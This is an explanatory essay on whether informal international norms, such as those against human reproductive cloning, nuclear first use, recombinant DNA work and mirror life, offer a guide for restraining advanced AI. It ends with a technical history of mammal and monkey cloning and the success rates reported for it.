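# Informal international norms against technologies, and when they are a guide for AI

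## What an informal norm against a technology is, and what has to be judged

An informal international norm against a technology is an expectation shared across countries that nobody should build it or that nobody should use it. Disapproval and loss of standing uphold the norm, whereas a treaty relies on legal obligation. The most cited example is the norm against human reproductive cloning, which means creating a child with the same nuclear genes as an existing or earlier person. Some campaigners cite this example as evidence that the world could hold back dangerous artificial intelligence (AI).

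Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, used human cloning as a precedent for AI in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He said that anyone able to clone people and improve their DNA could make a great deal of money, but that scientists and the public discussed the idea in the 1970s and found it disgusting. Stigma and then bans followed, he said, and nobody meets human clones on the street. "We can do it again," he concluded. Besides the absence of clones, his conclusion requires that there was money to be made, that disgust rather than some other obstacle stopped the work, and that AI resembles cloning in the ways that matter.

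A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, adds full autonomy and the power to overwhelm a country's security institutions to that definition in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is not what the campaigners want to prohibit.

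### Norms, taboos and laws

Political scientists generally define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", the definition given in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). The phrase "actors with a given identity" matters because a norm sets out what particular actors, such as states, surgeons or AI companies, must or must not do. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, contrasts this with a principle such as "information ought to be free", which assigns no duty to anyone. By her test, a declaration that AI should benefit humanity is a principle, no matter how many governments sign it.

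Announcing a rule does not create a norm either. In Finnemore's example, the US government condemned commercial cyber espionage for some time without much effect on what other states thought proper. A norm began to take shape only when China, the UK and other G20 countries signed on. Norms also vary in strength, and some may hold in only one region.

A taboo is a norm so strong that most actors do not consider the forbidden act an option. The standard example is the nuclear taboo, which Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, describes as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. She argues that the taboo is strong partly because the line is clear, and a state that crosses it is immediately in a new situation with consequences nobody can foresee. Stigma is the disgrace attached to a technology and to the people who work on it, so it is one of the penalties that enforce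 a norm or taboo.

A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It may express a norm that people already hold, or it may delay the activity while no norm yet exists. Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and codes that state rules but are not legally binding. Finnemore mentions one example that worked reasonably well, the voluntary cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Firms adopted it widely, and doing so helped them show suppliers and governments that they intended to behave responsibly.

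Treaties and statutes, unlike informal norms, are legally binding. A treaty binds the states that join it, and the strongest treaties have an institution that checks compliance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the leading case, because the treaty sets the commitments and the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies them. A statute binds people within one country, and that country's courts enforce it. In September 2026, Alex Sobel MP brought a bill to prohibit superintelligence to the UK Parliament. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls it the world's first such bill. It would become a statute if Parliament passed it.

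Norms and laws often occur together, but either can exist without the other. When Tannenwald wrote, there was a taboo against using nuclear weapons even though no international law explicitly prohibited their use, and the United States and other nuclear powers had consistently voted against UN resolutions that called it illegal. Conversely, Finnemore cites Saudi Arabia's signing of the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women as a reminder that writing a belief into law does not show that the signatories hold it.

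Scholars disagree about how much a norm can do without law. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that guidelines and voluntary frameworks "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors" and that only automatic, material penalties work. Its evidence comes from nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. All three have binding powers, so none of them could be a case in which disapproval alone was enough. Tannenwald's evidence suggests that a norm can restrain states without such penalties, at least for nuclear weapons. She finds that the taboo against using them restrained the United States even where it had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

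### What the norm forbids

People may object to research into how a technology could work, to development of a working version, to deployment (putting it into service), or only to a particular use of it.

The sponsors of two American bills agreed that cloning to produce children should be banned, but disagreed about cloning for biomedical research. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes one bill that would have banned the first and approved the second with some restrictions. A 2009 bill from Representative Bart Stupak would have banned both. Neither bill came to a vote.

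Controls on nuclear proliferation apply to development. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* points out that they restrict uranium enrichment but not the study of uranium chemistry.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, which it had already built, from wide release because the model could carry out cyberattacks, as Miotti recounts in Persuasion. A norm could likewise restrict a technology's deployment but not its development. One company's decision is not yet a norm, however, since a norm needs a group that shares the expectation.

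The nuclear taboo applies only to the first use of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states possess the weapons for the time being and prepare to use them, and the taboo does not forbid them to do either.

Precedents mislead when a speaker treats a norm against one stage of a technology, such as its use, as evidence for a norm against another, such as its development. Miotti wants a ban on *developing* superintelligence. To those who doubt that rival powers would agree to one, he replies that people said the same of nuclear non-proliferation, and that no nuclear weapon has been used in conflict since 1945. But that is a record of non-use, and states that wanted the bomb kept building it throughout those decades. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, many superintelligent systems would exist, even if none had yet been used against an enemy.

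### "Never" and "not yet"

Some norms have no end date. Tannenwald describes how the nuclear taboo survived repeated challenges from cleaner and smaller warheads. Other norms hold until a condition is met. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which prompted Tegmark's interview, proposed a norm of this kind. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* summarises it as asking for a halt until there is scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for that position, released a US poll with the statement. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

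Most people who worry about advanced AI seem to want to delay it. Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, observes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that thinkers concerned with the long-term future have generally wanted safe advanced AI to arrive eventually, both for its benefits and for help against other catastrophes. He thinks they would have reason to give it up permanently if, for example, they believed the chance of making it safe was astronomically small. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise describes a policy debate in which temporary moratoria and capability caps count as legitimate tools while evidence of safety is insufficient.

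A "not yet" norm needs somebody to decide when its condition has been met, and the people keenest to proceed will usually be the ones presenting the evidence. A "never" norm avoids this problem but asks more of people, because they must keep refusing a technology after it has become safe. Since the two kinds of norm fail in different ways, a "never" norm that has lasted fifty years is poor evidence that a "not yet" norm would last ten. The norm against cloning is hard to classify. Tegmark speaks of disgust, which better technique would not remove. But Futurism's *We’re Getting Closer to Cloning Humans. Here’s What’s Stopping Us* mentions American expert panels that called for a ban after judging the technology unsafe, an objection that better technique might remove.

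### How a norm changes what people do

In the simplest case, people believe that the act is wrong. Tannenwald finds at the core of the nuclear taboo an old moral intuition that it is wrong to kill the innocent and to cause excessive destruction. Someone who holds such a belief will refrain even when nobody would find out and even when they lose something by refraining.

Others refrain because they fear what would happen to them if they broke the norm. Finnemore compares them to people who wear neckties or high heels without liking either. States and firms may resent a norm and still conform because they want to keep their standing in a group or because they value its purpose. For a scientist, standing brings grants, publication and cooperation from colleagues. Futurism's article notes that human cloning would take so much money and equipment that almost anyone attempting it would have to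 answer to a review board, and that scientists know their peers would shun them. The article allows for one exception, a "mad billionaire" working privately, which shows that this kind of pressure is weaker on anyone who can do without the group.

Expecting a ban can also keep people away from a technology. Maas gives the example of mechanised sawmills in England, which investors and inventors avoided for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Those investors thought the ban already existed, but an investor who expects one next year has much the same reason not to pay for a plant that the state will close. Stigma can produce this effect by making a future ban look likely. The effect fades if legislators make it clear that no ban is coming.

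All three motives produce the same outward behaviour until the norm comes under strain, as when a rich outsider appears or a government changes its mind. A norm that rests on one motive may then collapse in conditions that a norm resting on another would survive.

### How to tell that a norm exists

States' conduct alone is weak evidence of a norm. Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as the belief about non-use, not non-use itself. Some scholars think that belief has little to do with why states have not used nuclear weapons. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, describes their view that states have followed a "tradition" of non-use out of prudence, because they fear the precedent a nuclear strike would set. Both theories predict decades without a nuclear strike, so deciding between them requires evidence other than conduct.

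Some evidence that a norm exists comes from the excuses states make for breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States explaining why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea. Without a norm against mines, the US government would have had nothing to explain. Such an excuse is good evidence that the norm exists, but it also shows that the norm failed to control the behaviour. This is why they insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

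Sanctions are the other main source of evidence for a norm. Breaking a norm brings disapproval or stigma, and sometimes much heavier penalties. After the Gulf War, states applied near-universal sanctions to Iraq and ran intrusive inspections there, and Finnemore and Sikkink credit the established norms against chemical and biological weapons with making that coordination possible. But when people have fully absorbed a norm, they take it for granted and don't discuss it. The strongest norms may therefore be the hardest to detect in current debate, and a researcher has to go back to the years when people still argued about them, or wait for a breach.

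The absence of a technology is therefore not enough to show that a norm is holding it back. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and Maas attributes the delay to nobody having noticed the opportunity. Human cloning raises a similar doubt. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, President Clinton declared a moratorium on human cloning, but MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly* remarked that it "stops nothing", since no such research was known to be under way. Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* quotes the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge as saying that nobody has really suggested a good reason for cloning a person. If he is right, the norm may have prohibited something that few people wanted to do.

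Maas also warns against the opposite error of overlooking real restraint. People remember failures of arms control better than abandoned projects, and later observers tend to assume that whatever nobody built was never feasible. In a few of the cases he collected, worry about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure does appear to have driven the decision to hold back, though he concedes that motives are often hard to separate.

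### The order of judgement

An argument from a precedent to AI is best judged in steps, because an early error undermines the later steps. The first step is to establish which act the norm forbids, at which stage, for whom, and whether permanently or until some condition is met. The next is to trace how the norm formed, especially whether scientists and campaigners had made the act unacceptable before legislators moved or only afterwards. That history helps with the hardest step, which is to determine whether the norm caused the restraint or whether cost, technical difficulty, lack of demand or ordinary law would have produced it anyway.

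Even if a norm appears to have caused the restraint, its strength still has to be judged by what happened when someone broke it, and by how well it held when a powerful state or a rich company badly wanted what it forbade. Decades of compliance by people who were never tempted are weak evidence that a norm will hold under pressure.

Asking how far AI resembles the precedent is worthwhile only after that. In 2022, Maas named several features that seem to have helped past restraint: a long development time with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, control of the technology by a single institution, and public aversion. He judged all of them absent or weaker for AI.

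## Tracing how a norm forms: scientists' moratoria from Asilomar to mirror life

Political scientists often trace how an international norm forms with the "norm life cycle", a model that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed in 1998. In this model, a norm emerges, spreads quickly once enough states have accepted it, and eventually becomes taken for granted. The model's main examples are women's suffrage and the laws of war. Moratoria that scientists impose on their own research follow a different course, because the scientists who propose the rule would often be bound by it.

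### The norm life cycle

Norms start with norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who campaign to make an act unacceptable. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He wanted armies to treat the wounded and medical staff as neutrals. Commanders regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. Finnemore and Sikkink think new norms always have to compete like this with older norms and established interests. Campaigners also need an organisation to work through. Some set one up, as Dunant did, while others use an existing body such as the United Nations, whose other business then affects what they can promote.

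The entrepreneurs try to persuade enough governments to reach a tipping point, which rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. American campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and more than eighty years later, in 1930, twenty states had accepted it, roughly a third of the total. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines moved much faster. Sixty states, again about a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 that had joined the Ottawa treaty by December.

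A state is critical to a norm if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree, since the norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to support the treaty. By this test, a ban on an advanced technology depends more on support from the few countries able to build it than on how many countries sign.

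The "cascade" follows the tipping point, and most of the pressure during it comes from abroad. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but countries that did so later often faced no such pressure. Governments that have accepted a norm praise those that follow and criticise those that don't, and they sometimes add sanctions or incentives. A government may give way because it wants to keep its standing, because its own citizens judge it partly by what other countries say about it, or because its leaders want to think well of themselves.

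In the last stage, internalisation, people comply almost automatically. Much of this happens through professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and economists what to value as well as what to know. This matters for research moratoria because a profession could internalise a norm in its laboratories and journals long before a third of the world's governments had considered it.

Finnemore and Sikkink also collect hypotheses about which norms will succeed. Norms should do better if they are clear and specific, or if they resemble existing norms. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people should do especially well when the causal chain between the act and the harm is short. This would explain why the suffrage campaign succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, did not. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, doubts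 that the nature of an act determines whether a norm against it succeeds. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet only they attracted such a prohibition.

The model is more useful for describing a norm that has already spread than for predicting whether a new one will. Its proposers admit that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point or how to predict when and where they will.

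### What the model leaves out

Critics say the model pays too little attention to opponents. In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield (2015) argues that early researchers mostly studied norms that spread, so they saw resistance only where it failed. He calls the defenders of an existing order "norm antipreneurs" and argues that they have tactical advantages when that order is entrenched. He discusses, for example, the campaign for global labour standards. Opponents, mainly in developing countries, called the standards a new form of protectionism, and the campaign largely failed.

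His argument suggests that people who want to restrain a technology have an advantage before anyone has built it, because they are defending the status quo. Once companies sell it and customers rely on it, the advantage passes to those who oppose restraint.

In the early models, a norm's content is also fixed. Krook and True (2012), in *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms*, observe that norms keep changing after they emerge. Two governments can therefore endorse the same norm at different times and commit to different things.

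The life cycle also omits decay. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) points out that it stops at internalisation and that scholars had paid far less attention to how norms collapse than to how they arise. García Iommi's *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019) adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced. It also uses the prohibition of torture to argue that people keep contesting a norm even after internalising it.

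Scholars disagree about how often norms die. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) list norms that other scholars have pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. They argue that compliance rises and falls and interpretations shift, but the norms usually survive. However, a norm that survives with many exceptions may not restrain any of the actors who matter for stopping a technology.

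Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, ask why successful challengers abolish some norms but only limit others. They associate abolition with strong challengers, a precise norm and a changing environment. A clear rule spreads more easily than a vague one, but if they are right, it is also more likely to be abolished when challenged, because it leaves less room for reinterpretation when circumstances change.

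### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In the summer of 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, gave a lecture in Erice, Sicily, about joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes his recollection that about eighty people then sat up until midnight, drinking beer and discussing the possible hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. One worry was that altered bacteria might endanger public health. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

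At first only a small circle of scientists discussed these concerns. After a conference on nucleic acids in 1973 they decided to go public, and on 26 July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria resistance genes their species did not already have, or that would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. They also warned scientists not to join other animal DNA to plasmids "lightly", but did not ask them to halt this work. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two pioneers of gene cloning, also signed the letter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

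The moratorium was to last until an international meeting could consider the risks. That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nobody could measure the hazards without doing some of the experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who said that the analysis of benefits and hazards was "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". The experiments were themselves risky because recombinant DNA work needs microbes, which are easy to release by accident and can multiply quickly.

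The participants agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its effectiveness as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into classes with corresponding levels of containment, and recommended both physical and biological barriers. They also wanted safer host organisms and safer vectors, which carry DNA into a host. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that the risk estimates were to be intuitive at first, and that scientists would re-examine them as knowledge improved.

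In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines for the laboratories it supported. It loosened them over the following years as research continued without the disasters people had feared. The European Molecular Biology Organization ran a standing advisory committee on recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1980.

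The letter had stopped some experiments for about seven months, and the Asilomar meeting then set the conditions under which most of them could go ahead. This makes Asilomar a good precedent for pausing research until safety rules are in place, but a much weaker one for giving it up permanently.

The halt probably held because it was easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the scientists who ran them knew one another. Some of those best placed to break the moratorium had signed the letter that proposed it. American researchers also relied heavily on the same public funder, so defying their colleagues could have put their grants at risk. The wait was short, so scientists who complied could still hope to do the experiments later. We can't tell from one case which of these conditions was essential. A company that expected to lose a market to a rival during an indefinite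 halt would have had none of these reasons to wait.

The episode also fits the life cycle poorly. A small part of one profession proposed the moratorium, and it ended before any large group of states could adopt it. Government became involved afterwards, mainly through the agency that funded the research.

Critics complain that the scientists defined the problem as one they could solve themselves. The public debate raised wider questions, such as whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the new techniques would lead to genetic engineering of humans (*A Controversy On Tape*). Asilomar's working groups were asked to identify biohazards from plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of more complex organisms. None was assigned the deliberate use of the technology for weapons. Lawyers, physicians and journalists attended, but it remained a meeting about laboratory safety rather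 than a public decision about whether to proceed.

Because Asilomar had a narrow agenda, its participants never had to settle the disagreements that make a permanent prohibition hard, such as who may decide and what to do about states that want weapons. The usual defence is that a short meeting could only deal with the most urgent problem, and that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement on anything. That is a fair defence of Asilomar as a safety meeting, but it has also become a model for later efforts, including the genome-editing summits and the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which took its name.

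### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Under the 14-day limit, researchers may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The limit has lasted much longer than the moratorium on recombinant DNA, and the committees behind it consulted the public far more widely than the moratorium's organisers did.

The fourteen-day limit on embryo research followed the birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Her birth showed that scientists could create and sustain human embryos outside the body. In 1979 an ethics board at the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare cautiously supported research on such embryos, on condition that nobody kept them alive in the laboratory beyond fourteen days. The board held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than two thousand documents from the public. At the time,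 fourteen days "seemed like more than enough", as Appleby and Bredenoord (2018) put it in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* In Britain a committee under Mary Warnock endorsed the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law after six years of public discussion.

The number has a biological basis. Around day fourteen the "primitive streak" appears, a visible line marking the embryo's first significant organisation. After that point an embryo no longer seems able to split into twins, so some people argue that it only then becomes an individual. Warnock's committee declined to say when an embryo becomes a person, according to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*. The committee relied partly on the benefits of research and partly on the scientific advice of the embryologist Anne McLaren. People could accept the resulting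 rule without agreeing on the moral question, and researchers could check it by counting days or looking for the streak under a microscope.

The rule then spread widely. Britain's 1990 Act made it a criminal offence to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* recounts. Canada, South Korea and Sweden also put the limit into law. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) finds some version of the limit in almost every country whose laws or guidelines specifically permit embryo research. But several countries never accepted the compromise. Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey ban human embryo research altogether, while Israel regulates it without naming a limit. The United States bars federal funding for such work, but privately funded researchers may legally go beyond fourteen days. *Rethinking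 Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) reports that scientists appeared to respect the limit everywhere, whatever its legal status.

For most of that time, the fourteen-day limit didn't prohibit anything scientists could do, so their long record of compliance proves little. Matthews and colleagues point out that when the committees chose fourteen days, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in culture for more than five or six. Supporters of embryo research therefore lost little by agreeing, while opponents gave up the complete ban they wanted.

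The first real test came in 2016, when one team in the United States and another in the United Kingdom reported growing embryos for up to fourteen days, ending their experiments by then or when the primitive streak formed. The British team was legally required to stop, but the American team stopped out of respect for an international norm. Its decision is better evidence that the norm had some influence than all the earlier compliance. Still, the team gave up little by stopping, because researchers had only just gained access to the second week of development and had plenty left to learn there.

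Scientists soon began to argue for a longer limit, saying that later embryos could help to explain infertility, the effects of toxic chemicals and problems in the early formation of the nervous system. Some suggested twenty-eight days, others a biological event such as the closure of the neural tube, and others case-by-case review. Those who wanted to keep the limit replied that dropping it as soon as it began to bind would suggest that scientists could not be trusted to honour a compromise. Warnock herself opposed any change without more rigorous debate, as did Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the British team and had more to gain than most from a longer limit.

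Technology also created a way round the rule. Researchers can use stem cells to make "embryoids", which mimic particular stages of an embryo's development but cannot become fully functional embryos. An embryoid may imitate a stage that a real embryo reaches around day seventeen in less than fourteen days and without forming a primitive streak. Neither its age nor a check for the streak would then show that it had reached a stage the rule was meant to prohibit. Many scientists argue that the rule should not apply to embryoids.

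In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a leading professional society, withdrew its endorsement of the 14-day limit, according to *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines*. It did so within five years of the experiments that first made the limit a practical constraint on research. In *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022) made their own proposal for reform from China, which had adopted the limit. The society's decision could not repeal Britain's Act or any other national law. Law has a practical advantage over professional disapproval here, because researchers in those countries remained bound after part of the profession had changed its mind.

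### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one form of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and most of its key sugars are "right-handed". Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Chemists have worked with individual mirror molecules for decades, but nobody has made a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026), in the RAND publication *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says that scientists might be able to make one in the next ten to thirty years.

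The danger arises because biological defences depend on the shapes of molecules. An immune system might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. If so, it could cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems with little to stop it. However, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* mentions that it would start with fewer usable nutrients. British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might also make ordinary cells harder for it to infect, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Nobody has observed such an organism, so both the fears and the reassurances are inferred from known biology.

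In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. Several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research but changed their minds after studying the risks. This made them unusually credible advocates for a new norm, since they were asking others to abandon a project they had wanted to pursue themselves. But they also estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, so most of them had no working programme to give up.

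Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That year, John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) repeats the remark in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* and adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of the scientists who think mirror organisms will become possible want to ban or heavily restrict the research. The difficulty is deciding which research to include.

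Most of the objections concern precursor work, research on mirror molecules and components that could one day form part of a mirror cell. Mirror molecules make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and they do not prompt immune reactions. A ban that covered them would give up medical benefits to prevent an organism that most of the chemists involved don't want to build. Campaigners generally accept this objection. According to kz24.news, scientists are not seeking a ban on all mirror biology, and their main red line is a cell that can live and reproduce by itself. The Straits Times likewise calls for limiting work aimed at mirror life and screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, without restricting useful mirror molecules.

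A limit that bans only the creation of a living mirror cell may come too late. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a 2026 RAND report, which warns that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. The report also predicts few reliable early warning signs. If that is right, Asilomar's method of starting with a rough estimate of risk and adjusting containment with experience would not work, because a single mistake could be irreversible. Society would need a limit somewhere in the precursor work, where the benefits are real and the danger is still hypothetical. Agreement is hardest to win there, and a campaign against only the living cell leaves that earlier limit undecided.

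The RAND report recommends that the United States engage other scientific powers, especially China, through shared risk assessments and early work on norms. In the norm life cycle, China is a critical state, because a prohibition without it could fail however many other countries joined. The report warns that an effort limited to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It also warns that some scientists may go ahead anyway, because they reject the evidence of danger or believe they can control the organism. Others might want it as a weapon. Disapproval from colleagues is unlikely to deter a weapons programme, so the report proposes monitoring, verification and other forms of deterrence alongside collective restraint.

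In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board also warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September, according to kz24.news. But in November Glickstein still described the policy discussions as emerging. The norm has considerable support among the scientists closest to the work but is nowhere near a tipping point among states. Until a laboratory comes close to making a mirror cell, most scientists will give up about as little by supporting the norm as embryologists gave up under the 14-day limit in 1984.

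## The main precedent: human reproductive cloning

Laboratories have cloned mammals since 1996 and human embryos since about 2013, whereas nobody has yet made a mirror cell. Anyone who refrains from cloning a person today is therefore forgoing something that might work. The remaining step is to place a cloned human embryo in a woman's uterus, and nearly every rule on human cloning forbids it.

### How nuclear transfer works

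Scientists clone adult mammals by somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is an ordinary body cell, not an egg or sperm, and its nucleus contains nearly all of the animal's DNA. Scientists replace the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of a somatic cell. The egg then has a full set of genes from one animal, rather than the half set from each of two that fertilisation would give it. But a skin or udder cell uses only some of its genes, and the egg has to reset the others before it can grow into a whole body. Biologists call this reprogramming, and many cloning failures happen because it is incomplete.

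Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, describe producing Dolly the sheep at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. They grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe. They stopped the cells dividing by cutting the serum in the culture medium from 10% to 0.5% for five days, because they thought an egg could reprogramme a resting nucleus more easily. They also collected eggs from Scottish Blackface ewes and removed the chromosomes. Electrical pulses fused each emptied egg with an udder cell and started the egg developing, as a sperm normally would. The embryos grew for six days in the tied-off oviducts of other sheep, and surrogate ewes then received the ones that had developed.

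The pulses fused 277 eggs with udder cells, and 29 of these grew into embryos fit for transfer. The team placed all 29 in 13 ewes. One ewe became pregnant, and Dolly was born in July 1996. She looked like a Finn Dorset, not like the Blackface ewe that carried her, and a DNA test matched her to the udder cells.

Of the 277 fused eggs in the attempt that produced Dolly, the other 276 failed before an ultrasound scan could detect a fetus. The common summary, "277 attempts for one lamb", can be misread as 276 miscarriages or dead lambs. The National Academies' *Animal Reproductive Cloning Data Tables on Reproductive Cloning Efficiency and Defects* lists Dolly's success rate as 0.36% of the fused eggs but 3.4% of the embryos transferred. Losses later in pregnancy were still severe. Across the whole project, which also used cells from a fetus and an embryo, Wilmut and colleagues lost 62% of the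 fetuses they detected, compared with an estimated 6% after natural mating. Eight lambs were born alive, and one of those died within minutes.

A cloned child would resemble a much younger identical twin of the donor, but would be less like the donor than most identical twins are like each other. A little DNA lies outside the nucleus, in the mitochondria, and comes mostly or entirely from the egg. The clone would also develop in a different womb and have a different life.

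### From sheep to monkeys

*Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (Novak, Brand and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had cloned 56 species and subspecies by nuclear transfer by 2025. Published success rates still average between less than 1% and 3%, usually measured as live births per embryo transferred. Better reprogramming has raised the rate to more than 23% in mice and cattle, but only to about 2% in pigs. The paper, written partly by staff of Revive & Restore, a group that promotes cloning to save endangered species, stresses that clones which survive the period around birth can expect a normal lifespan. Four sheep cloned from the same cells as Dolly all reached old age. This is encouraging for breeders, who can accept early deaths, but it would not reassure a doctor, because much of the danger to a cloned child would come in the womb and just after birth.

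Monkeys are the best available guide to what would happen in humans. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai produced the first two surviving monkeys cloned by somatic cell nuclear transfer, long-tailed macaques named Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Macaque Monkey Cloning by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2019) says they were born on 27 November and 5 December 2017, and the journal *Cell* published the work in 2018. The team added chemicals that helped the egg reprogramme the nucleus. Producing the two animals took 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers, according to the head of the institute, quoted in CGTN's *Chinese scientists clone monkeys in world first*.

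Both came from the cells of a fetus. The team also tried cells from adult monkeys, which matters because copying a living adult would require adult cells. GeekWire reported that the two clones born that way lived for only a few hours, and that the whole project used more than 400 eggs and 260 transferred embryos. The researchers did better in 2019, when they cloned five macaques from the cells of a monkey they had gene-edited to disrupt its body clock (*Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*).

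Rhesus macaques, which are used heavily in medical research, proved harder to clone. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the same institute, reports the transfer of 484 embryos into 96 surrogates. One baby was born alive, and it died within a day. The researchers found that cloned embryos had lost some of the chemical marks that distinguish the mother's copy of certain genes from the father's, and that the placentas had abnormal growth and calcium deposits.

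They therefore gave the clone a different placenta. An early embryo has an outer layer, which becomes most of the placenta, and an inner cluster of cells, which becomes the body. The researchers took an embryo made by injecting a sperm into an egg, removed its inner cluster, and replaced it with the inner cluster from a cloned embryo. They transferred eleven of these combined embryos and obtained one healthy male, which had lived for more than two years when they wrote up the work.

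| Donor cells and method | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, adult udder cells (Dolly) | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, adult cells | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
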